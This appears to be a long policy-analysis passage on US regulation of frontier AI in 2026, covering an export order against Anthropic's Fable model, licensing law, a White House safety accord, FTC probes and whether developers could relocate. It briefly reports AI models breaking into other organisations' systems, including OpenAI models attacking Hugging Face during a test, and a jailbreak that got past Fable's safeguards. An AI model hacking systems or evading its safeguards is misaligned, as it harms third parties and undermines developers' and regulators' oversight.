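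The law firm HSF Kramer concluded that companies in this position may get faster and better results by negotiating than by suing. That is sensible advice for one company, but it leaves the legal question open for everyone. The Commerce Department can still send another letter, and the recipient will also have to choose between negotiating and suing.

The episode also shows how much legal force matters. Anthropic refused when officials asked it to withdraw Fable, but it obeyed the same evening when they ordered it to block foreigners' access, although it thought the evidence was poor. Two weeks later, OpenAI complied without an order, having seen what could happen to a company that refused a request.

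### What a lawful licensing system would need

Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models if it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass such a law for it to survive in court. This is because deciding which frontier models Americans may use would almost certainly fall under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress (*West Virginia v. EPA*).

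The law would also have to respect the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the programs that engineers write to train a model, because engineers use them to exchange ideas, as Bernstein did with his encryption code. It probably does not protect weights, which are machine instructions that nobody can read. A model has no free-speech rights of its own, but people use its answers to express themselves, and the Supreme Court has long protected the right to receive information as well as to give it.

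If a model or its answers count as speech, requiring a licence to release the model is a prior restraint, meaning a limit the government imposes before anyone speaks. Courts allow such licensing systems if they have four safeguards, but the order and the review framework had almost none of them.

| Safeguard | Export order of 12 June | Framework of 1 August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear standard for refusal | None given | Classified |
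| Prompt decision | No deadline | Up to 30 days, but no known rule for an unfinished review |
| Review by a court | Mainly constitutional claims | No right to sue under the executive order |
| Government must justify a refusal | No | Unknown |

The safeguards are unnecessary if a rule regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, regardless of its content. Some safety rules might qualify, but a test of whether a model will explain how to make a bioweapon is about content. A court would then ask whether the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than it must. Mark and Scher think a careful law could pass. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching two terrorist groups to resolve conflicts peacefully, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Regulators could therefore act on a future danger. They would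 find it easier to justify rules on biological weapons than on loss of control, which some judges might find too speculative.

A flat ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to prove that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm.

A developer should also have a chance to respond before it loses a product. Judge Lin had found that the Pentagon denied Anthropic that chance in March, and 90 minutes on a Friday evening is only slightly better.

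The Atlantic Council proposes a published standard that would state which abilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, would examine the model, and the department could restrict it only after CAISI made a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. Congress would see the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence.

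Most of this would help, but two details need work. Fable came back after 18 days, so a 30-day limit would not have brought it back any sooner. A hearing within a few days would be more useful. Requiring ongoing harm is also too strict, because a model that can disable a power grid is worth stopping before anyone uses it that way. Requiring a finding of serious and probable harm would be better.

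Regulators also need milder remedies. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government has no option between ignoring a problem and imposing emergency controls. In Fable's case, officials could have required Anthropic to block the reported technique within a week while the model stayed available. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to block it and negotiate its other commitments.

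### The bills since June

Congress has not enacted any of this. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, names the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with some of the problems, but neither bill had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act's disclosure and audit rules would not by themselves give the government a lawful way to stop a release.

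The measure senators were negotiating in September comes closer because it would provide two of the things missing in June: a statute that lets the government block a model, and a way to appeal. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question of remote use, but would give the Commerce Department more power without requiring a safety standard.

### Licensing, security or retaliation?

People with very different politics agree that the United States now has de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, although no single step created it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion and added that even the administration did not know what a developer had to do to get approval. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a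 de facto model licensing system*, took the government's treatment of GPT-5.6 as the answer to whether it was singling out Anthropic, as many people had wondered.

They are right about the effect. OpenAI had a finished product it wanted to sell, but it waited for officials to agree. The White House can truthfully say that no rule required this, but that is little comfort to a developer that remembers what happened in June. The system still has gaps, because it depends on officials noticing a model and on its developer fearing those officials. It gives Washington little control over a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights.

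One reason to see the order as a security measure is that the report of a flaw in Fable came from Amazon, which had little reason to exaggerate because it had invested heavily in Anthropic and sold it computing power. Officials also knew that only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities. If one jailbreak worked, a worse one might follow. Christakis acknowledges in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a legitimate concern about cybersecurity, but adds that it may have been disproportionate. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have done something similar.

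Later evidence does not justify an 18-day shutdown. Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the code that exploited one of the flaws. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. If they were right, the order did not keep these capabilities from foreign hackers, who could use Kimi instead.

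The order was also poorly suited to the danger. American criminals can misuse a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones can, and Rozenshtein warned that a ban on Anthropic's foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. A pause of a few days while experts checked Amazon's report would have been reasonable. After that, officials should have either explained the danger or let Fable return.

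The suspicion that the order was retaliation comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes the view that the administration was using the law to hurt a company it disliked. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also argues that politics played a part. Defense Secretary Hegseth gave this suspicion some support when he celebrated the order and said it proved the Pentagon right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building". Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

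This is much weaker evidence than Anthropic had in March, when it could point to a memo in which the Pentagon complained about its statements to the press. Hegseth did not write the export order, and within two weeks the government had also limited OpenAI, which was on far better terms with the Pentagon. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Most likely, officials were alarmed by a report from a source they trusted, had no procedure for checking it and were angry that Anthropic would not cooperate. The earlier quarrel may have made them quicker to coerce the company, but nobody has shown that it caused the order.

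### What changed in practice

The most immediate change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests to Fable and blocks dangerous ones. CAISI tested the classifier, which Anthropic says stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts more programmers doing ordinary work. The gain in safety is probably small, because other models will give programmers the help it withholds.

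The early access Anthropic promised could be worth much more. The company had let the government test models for nearly two years, but it now also offers access to the safeguards and will assign engineers to help the testers. Experts who can attack a model's defences before release are more likely to find a dangerous jailbreak than officials who hear about one from a competitor three days after release. The value of this access depends on the government having enough skilled testers, and the Atlantic Council describes CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director.

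Anthropic also opened a programme for security researchers to report jailbreaks and began setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it started to write a common scale of jailbreak severity. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would have scored very low on the first measure, but the two sides had no agreed scale on 12 June.

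The main change for OpenAI was a staged release, in which a small group had access for twelve days before the wider release. This gives defenders some time to repair their systems before criminals get the same tool, but twelve days is short for a hospital with old software.

Some effects of the order could make safety worse. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing problems with CAISI if doing so can lead to a ban. Companies that test each other's models may also stop reporting problems, since Amazon's report led to the shutdown of a product in which Amazon had a large stake. Anthropic has also changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' nationality. If it does, it could obey the next such order by cutting off only foreigners, and officials might issue one more readily because American customers would not notice.

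The reviews begin when a developer is nearly ready to share a model, so they can miss dangers that arise earlier. A review before release might not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face during a test, because a developer may run such tests long before it shows the model to anyone. The reviews also do not require outside audits or better protection for model weights.

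## The White House accord, auditors and consumer law, September–December 2026

On 29 September 2026, executives from six AI developers promised President Trump that their companies would hire outside auditors, which the federal reviews begun that summer did not require. The agreement has no penalties, but a company that misleads people about its compliance could still face them under consumer and securities law.

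### The four promises

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the administration's new term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

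1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep it from hacking into other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them

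Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but he announced no way to enforce it.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Both companies develop their own models and sell access to other developers' models, and they had signed the 2023 White House commitments.

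### Deadlines for hiring, but not for findings

The accord had no dates, but on 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates, which come from a White House statement.

| Deadline | Promise | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
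| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and authority |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see and when it reports |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether every company must meet the same standards |
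| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether the meeting has to happen |

A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract as late as December 31, and it does not have to publish the auditor's findings or delay a model if they are bad. The promise about the board is even weaker, because the White House said only that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could therefore say it had tried even if its committee never met.

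The accord should bring in auditors a year before Illinois requires them, but without that state's rules on auditors' financial ties and public summaries.

It is also unclear who will check the results. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February, only 12 days after the last deadline. An auditor hired at the end of December could hardly have examined a large developer by then.

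### When a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC, which enforces it, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Developers were free not to sign the accord, but any developer that told customers an outside auditor checked its models had to have such an auditor.

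A law firm's 2023 article, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”*, made this argument about the earlier White House commitments. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* also counts the FTC's consumer powers among the more promising ways to oversee AI without a new law.

The argument is strongest for claims that an investigator can check, such as whether a company has an auditor. Lawyers could argue for years about whether its controls are "robust". The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers. A hospital choosing a model might well care about an audit, but a student wanting essay help probably would not. A company can also limit its exposure by publicly withdrawing a promise before breaking it.

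Another route is California's SB 53, which forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their own safety frameworks. If a developer writes the accord's four promises into its framework, the state can seek a fine for breaking them.

### From a demand for documents to a deleted model

An FTC case usually goes through four stages:

1. **Investigation.** The FTC sends a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, for documents, written answers or testimony. It does not need a judge's approval, but it has to go to court if the company refuses to comply.
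2. **Complaint.** If the staff find a violation, they draft a complaint and usually offer a settlement. A company that rejects it can fight the case before an administrative judge or in federal court.
3. **Consent order.** A company that settles accepts an order, often for 20 years, which can require new safeguards and regular outside assessments.
4. **Penalties.** If the company breaks the order, the government can seek a fine for each violation. The maximum was $53,088 in 2025.

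The FTC can act against exaggerated safety claims before a disaster happens. In 2002 it accused Microsoft of exaggerating the security of Passport, its sign-in service, although it had found no break-ins. Microsoft agreed to run a security programme and have an outsider assess it every two years. A similar case against an AI developer could rest on tests that the company advertised but never ran.

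Companies have challenged this power with mixed results. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment details of more than 600,000 guests. Wyndham argued that the FTC had no authority over cybersecurity, but a federal appeals court disagreed in 2015. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order demanded reasonable security without explaining what the company had to do. An order against an AI developer would need much more specific duties than the accord contains.

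Facebook, now Meta, accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year. The 2019 order also required an independent privacy committee on the board, an outside assessor, and regular personal certifications from Zuckerberg that the company was complying. The accord, which Zuckerberg drafted, has a similar committee and outside check, but no personal certification and no fine.

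The FTC can also make a company delete a model. Everalbum, a photo app, trained facial recognition software on customers' photos without proper consent and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC ordered it to delete the photos from closed accounts and the models it had built with customers' photos. Losing a frontier model would hurt a developer far more than most fines. But the remedy suits a company that had no right to its training data, and a court would probably find it excessive for a false claim about an audit.

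The biggest weakness is that a first offence may cost a developer very little. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of recovering customers' money in federal court, and the agency usually cannot fine a company for deception until the company has broken an order or a specific rule. The size of a later fine depends on how a court counts violations. Counting one violation a day would limit the fine to $19.4 million a year, which a large developer could easily pay, but counting one for each of a million misled customers could in theory raise it to $53 billion.

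A later administration can also cancel an FTC order. In 2024 the agency imposed one on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025 under a White House instruction to remove burdens on AI innovation, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* reports that the agency would act on AI only when it had concrete evidence of unfair or deceptive conduct.

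### The enquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' systems. The investigation became public on 30 September, the day after the companies signed the accord (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Signing evidently gave them no immunity, because the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand on 14 October.

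In each demand, which ran to more than 50 pages, the FTC asked about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Investigators need the marketing material because, in a deception case, they compare what a company told customers with what it did. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

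On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, the same day the company started pitching its shares to investors. People at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The investigation already puts some pressure on Anthropic, because a company selling shares has to explain such an investigation to every buyer.

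The break-ins themselves probably fit the ban on unfair practices better than the ban on deception, because Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models attacked, was not harmed by believing an OpenAI advertisement. To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show that consumers suffered substantial harm, that they could not reasonably have avoided it, and that it outweighed any benefits. Substantial harm could be difficult to prove if the models did little damage.

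Politics could also weaken the case, because Trump wants the industry to police itself. When he listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Still, the companies have a reason to take their promises seriously, since the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, could investigate a broken one and is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the accord's deadlines.

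Consumer law can also discourage safeguards. In a 2026 proposal, the FTC suggested that a company may be deceiving customers if it alters a model's answers in ways they would not expect without telling them. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that complying with a state law would be no defence. A developer that secretly made its model give worse answers to dangerous questions might also be deceiving customers. It could avoid this by telling them about the safeguard, though a detailed description might help criminals get around it.

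State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue if the FTC does not. Several attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October for allegedly misleading users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. Many state consumer laws allow fines for a first offence, which fills a gap in the FTC's powers. OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. According to Duball, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot escape liability by saying its model acted on its own.

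The task force has announced that AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents. Curi writes that the task force was responding to Anthropic's allegedly "fraudulent" use of government systems. It is unclear which law would let the task force punish a company that did not report an incident.

### What a company must tell its shareholders

Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describing the main risks to its business, important legal proceedings and the effects of government regulation. SEC staff can ask for clearer disclosure before the sale goes ahead, but they do not judge whether the company's products are safe.

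Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. It also said it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it was unclear which laws would apply when its chatbot caused harm (quoted by Duball). The company added that the more a model can do by itself, the more damage an error or a security failure might cause.

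Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue if the registration statement contains a false statement about something important or leaves out something the law requires. They do not have to prove that anyone lied on purpose. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated properly, so the banks' lawyers have a strong reason to check the registration statement and ask whether the safety tests it describes really took place.

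If a developer sold $50 billion of shares, and they lost a fifth of their value because investors learned that it never ran the tests it described, the buyers could claim up to $10 billion. That is nearly ten times the maximum fine that a company with a turnover of $35 billion could face under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Most such lawsuits settle for much less, and the company can reduce the damages by showing that the shares fell for other reasons.

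However, securities law mainly rewards disclosure. Investors who have read that a product might endanger humanity have little basis for claiming they weren't warned, so a developer can protect itself by describing a danger without reducing it.

That protection has a limit. In 2019 Facebook paid the SEC $100 million for telling investors that someone might misuse its customers' data when it knew that someone already had. A developer whose models have broken into other companies' systems could not safely tell investors only that such break-ins might happen. Specific claims about testing or audits carry the same legal risk if they are untrue.

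Investors can sue even when regulators stop pursuing a case. After Russian hackers compromised software made by SolarWinds, its shareholders settled their lawsuit for $26 million. The SEC sued in 2023 over the company's statements about its security, lost most of the case the next year and dropped the rest in November 2025.

Disclosure would also help with incident reporting. A rule the SEC adopted in 2023 gives public companies four business days to report a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it matters to investors. The theft of a frontier model's weights would almost certainly qualify, but a dangerous test result might not.

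A developer can avoid much of this by staying private. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu reports that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Section 11 does not cover private sales, so those investors would generally have to prove intentional or reckless fraud if they sued. They can demand information before they invest, but they don't have to share it with anyone else.

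### Why the companies signed

Some companies may have signed the accord because they feared harsher government action. In June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to switch off two models, and by September the FTC was investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI. Signatories promised to stop their models from hacking into other systems, a direct response to the break-ins that had alarmed officials.

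The accord's origins suggest a different motive. At a state dinner about a week before the lunch, Zuckerberg discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely decides which bills the House votes on. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported the conversation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang and sent the other executives a draft. Earlier that month, Zuckerberg had reportedly called Trump about a proposed AI regulator (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*).

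The companies had good reason to worry about legislation. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that even after their warm welcome at the White House, industry leaders were preparing for a Congress controlled by Democrats. Any company that wanted Congress to wait would have welcomed Johnson's statement after the lunch that technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI policy obsolete and that agreement on legislation was "elusive".

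The wish to avoid a law better explains the accord's text. A company wrote it, and it requires very little of its signatories. When officials had real power over Anthropic in June, they got early access to its future models and limits on who could use Mythos 5. The accord contains nothing comparable. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and the government is not known to have punished either.

Fear probably mattered more to Anthropic and OpenAI, which were already under investigation. Amodei had a separate reason to sign, since he has called for slower AI development and described the accord as only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

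The accord leaves room for legislation, saying it "may make sense to codify these steps" later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A bill to codify them would be a good test of the signatories' motives. A company that already meets the four promises would lose little by supporting the bill, and the law would apply to Microsoft and Amazon too.

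## Whether developers would leave, 2023–2026

Opponents of a safety law often warn that it will drive developers away, as OpenAI did when it opposed California's SB 1047. By December 2026, none of the leading American developers had moved its headquarters abroad, but several had withheld products from Europe, and some foreign customers had started looking for suppliers that the US government could not cut off.

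### Five ways to leave

A company can leave a country in five ways, and each one escapes different levers.

| What leaves | Levers it can escape | Levers that still apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal seat | Company law, some taxes | Rules on sales, exports, staff and data centres |
| Headquarters and staff | Summonses and arrests, limits on foreign employees | Rules on products sold in the old country |
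| Compute | Conditions on land, power and domestic chip supply | American export rules, which follow the chips |
| Model weights | Seizure, and orders to the data centre that held them | Chip controls, because the weights must run somewhere |
| A product | Rules on sales, such as the EU AI Act | The home government's rules |

Moving the legal seat is mostly paperwork, so companies do it fairly readily. Tesla moved its seat from Delaware to Texas in June 2024, a few months after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package. The move gave Tesla friendlier company law, but California's rules still applied to the cars it sold there. California's SB 53 would likewise still apply to a developer that moved its seat. Moving the seat abroad saves less tax than it once did, because since 2004 American law has generally taxed a company that does so as American if its old shareholders still own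 at least 80% of it.

Model weights are the easiest asset for a developer to move, but they are the least useful alone, because a developer that moved them to Geneva would still need thousands of chips to serve its customers.

Companies in earlier disputes mostly moved or withdrew only part of their operations, at little cost. Apple withdrew one encryption setting in Britain, VPN companies moved their servers out of India, Proton put new computers outside Switzerland, and RSA had its strong encryption written in Australia.

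### Threats to leave and their results

On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI could "cease operating" in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). Altman thought the draft overregulated the industry but had heard that lawmakers would pull it back, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, replied that lawmakers would not be "blackmailed" (The Decoder 2023).

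Altman's threat to leave Europe lasted about two days. He then wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Altman backtracks after threatening to exit Europe over overregulation concerns*. The Decoder doubted that OpenAI had ever meant to give up such a large market to Google. That seems right, and in 2025 OpenAI signed the whole code of practice written under the EU AI Act.

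Developers have been much more willing to hold back single products.

| Product | Wait in the EU | Main legal obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Bard chatbot | March to July 2023 | Privacy law |
| Meta's AI assistant | Postponed from June 2024 to March 2025 | Privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 to spring 2025 | Competition law, according to Apple |

All three products reached Europe within a year. Meta was stricter with the models it gave away, and from 2024 its licence barred people and companies in the EU from using those that handle images. These cases show that developers will delay a product over legal uncertainty, but they are weak evidence of how developers would respond to a compulsory safety test, because none of the obstacles was a rule about catastrophic risk.

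OpenAI's next reported threat was to leave California, its home state. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed this as a "last-ditch" option, according to SFist (2025). OpenAI wanted to turn its business, which a non-profit controlled, into a more ordinary company, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop it. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reports that about $19 billion of funding was at risk and that OpenAI said it had no concrete plans to move.

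Moving would not have ended the California attorney general's oversight of OpenAI, because the attorney general also supervises out-of-state charities that hold assets or do business in the state. Seven weeks after the report, OpenAI and the attorney general signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The attorney general agreed not to oppose the restructuring, and OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that the state had secured "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California".

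The commitment is weaker than Bonta made it sound. It is subject to the directors' legal duties and the non-profit's mission, and OpenAI can still move its headquarters after giving 21 days' notice. The safety terms in the memorandum are stronger. A committee of the non-profit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds, and the attorney general must receive advance notice of any material change to that power. California obtained these terms without an AI statute, because OpenAI badly needed the state not to sue.

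In 2026 the British government tried to attract Anthropic after the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Officials prepared proposals that ranged from a bigger London office to a second stock listing in the city, Reuters reported on 5 April, citing the Financial Times. The prime minister's office supported the effort. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, had already written to Dario Amodei to recommend the city, according to DIGIT.

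Anthropic soon announced an office for up to 800 people in London, where it had just over 200, according to City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*. Even the full office would be equivalent to only about 15% of the company's September headcount. OpenAI, which was on good terms with the Pentagon, announced a London office for 544 people at about the same time, so the city's researchers and customers probably mattered at least as much to Anthropic's expansion as the quarrel in Washington. In October, Anthropic filed in the United States to sell shares.

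### How China kept Manus

China has gone much further than the United States or Britain to keep an AI company from leaving. Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks, such as screening job applications, with little supervision. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Foreign money was easier to raise in Singapore. In the summer of 2025, Butterfly Effect turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

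Meta bought Manus that December and promised that Manus would end its services and operations in China. By then Manus had moved its legal seat and most of its staff out of the country and was withdrawing its product. The Chinese government began a review in January. Quartz (2026) reported that in March it called the two founders to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April, China's planning agency issued a one-line statement ordering everyone involved to withdraw from the sale, without giving reasons (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026).

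Meta said the deal was legal but did not contest the order. In August, Manus told users that it would become independent again and delete some of the data they had created since the sale (Stanciuc, 2026, *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*).

Although Beijing had no power over Singapore company law, it could still detain the founders after the company moved there. It could also put pressure on the buyer, Meta, because advertisers in China supplied about 11% of Meta's revenue in 2024.

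China has since made it harder to follow the same route:

- On 1 July it began supervising outbound investments throughout their lives, which is likely to mean closer checks on AI, according to Lim and Loo (2026), in *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion*.
- On 15 September it introduced rules that let officials stop citizens from leaving if they break technology-export rules and endanger industrial or technological security (ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026)). Officials had reportedly stopped senior AI engineers from travelling even before this, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026).
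- On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. These would cover Chinese models that companies install abroad, but not foreigners' use of them over the internet (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)).

The last proposal would let Chinese developers sell worldwide without moving the technology. Days later, a social media account linked to state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish their models and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

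These controls may push new companies to leave China earlier. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* quotes Duncan Clark, who advises companies on China, as saying the lesson is that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Fortune (2026) pointed out that founders might therefore start abroad. But an entrepreneur who works with Chinese founders told Lim and Loo that most of those founders were unfazed. It is too early to measure the effect.

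An American president could not easily copy the most effective part of this. The government can take the passport of someone facing criminal charges, but it has no general power to keep engineers in the country because of what they know.

### The case that American developers are stuck

Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. In Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, Woodruff argues that the president could stop a developer from leaving without detaining anyone. A company that wanted to be free of American power would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, and the government could block most of these:

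1. **Chips.** Shipping a company's own chips abroad counts as an export, even if it sells them to nobody. Smugglers often move a few thousand at a time, whereas a frontier developer would need to move millions out of data centres that officials already watch.
2. **Money.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A move would involve many of them, from leasing an office to paying a foreign data centre.
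3. **Banks and investors.** Nearly every large international bank does business in the United States and would avoid a company under American sanctions. The company would struggle even to pay salaries.
4. **New supplies.** Chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, so Washington could press them to stop supplying the company.

The government could use export controls or the emergency law without a vote in Congress. Woodruff expects wide political support for using them, because officials of both parties treat the country's lead in AI as a matter of national security. If Woodruff is right, a developer that threatens to leave over a federal safety law is bluffing.

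Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, reached a similar conclusion in March 2026, when some Europeans hoped to attract Anthropic. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, he argued that a frontier developer depends mainly on compute and capital, and that these Europeans were mistakenly treating it as a group of clever engineers who might prefer Paris.

Anthropic had about one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming into service at a single American project. All the public supercomputers in the EU's joint programme had roughly 57,000 AI chips. A Trainium2 does about two-thirds of the work of an H100, so even if every European chip matched an H100, this one project would give Anthropic nearly 12 times as much computing power as the EU programme. The EU's planned AI "gigafactories" will not open before 2028.

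Leicht's comparison leaves out private data centres in Europe, some of which are large. But American cloud companies own many of them, so using them would not give Anthropic much independence from the US government.

On capital, Leicht argued that Anthropic wanted to be the first big AI company to go public, and that moving to a smaller stock exchange would ruin that chance. This argument is already weaker, because Anthropic has filed to go public and OpenAI has postponed its own offering. After a successful offering, Anthropic would no longer have that chance to protect, but it would still need to keep growing to pay its enormous computing bills.

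### What the Supreme Court's tariff ruling changed

On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court limited the emergency law that Woodruff relies on. President Trump had used the law to impose tariffs on most of the world, and in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) the Court ruled six to three that he could not. The law lets a president "regulate" imports, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the Court did not read this as permission to impose tariffs. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the main reason was that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax.

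Woodruff replies in a footnote that a tariff is a tax, while stopping a developer from moving is an outright restriction. The dissent supports this reading. According to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, it noted that neither the majority nor the companies that sued disputed a president's power to ban all imports from a country in an emergency. The tariff ruling would probably prevent a president from using the law to charge a departing developer a fee, but not from freezing its bank accounts.

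Other limits could matter more. The threat must come largely from outside the United States, and an American company moving to London fits that requirement poorly. The president would have to argue that the danger was a foreign government's control of the model. The law also protects personal communications and "informational materials". Federal judges relied on these exceptions in 2020 when they blocked emergency orders against the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that its model's answers, and perhaps its weights, are informational materials.

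A court might accept that argument, but probably not before the freeze had done serious damage. Export controls would be harder still to fight.

### How a developer might leave slowly

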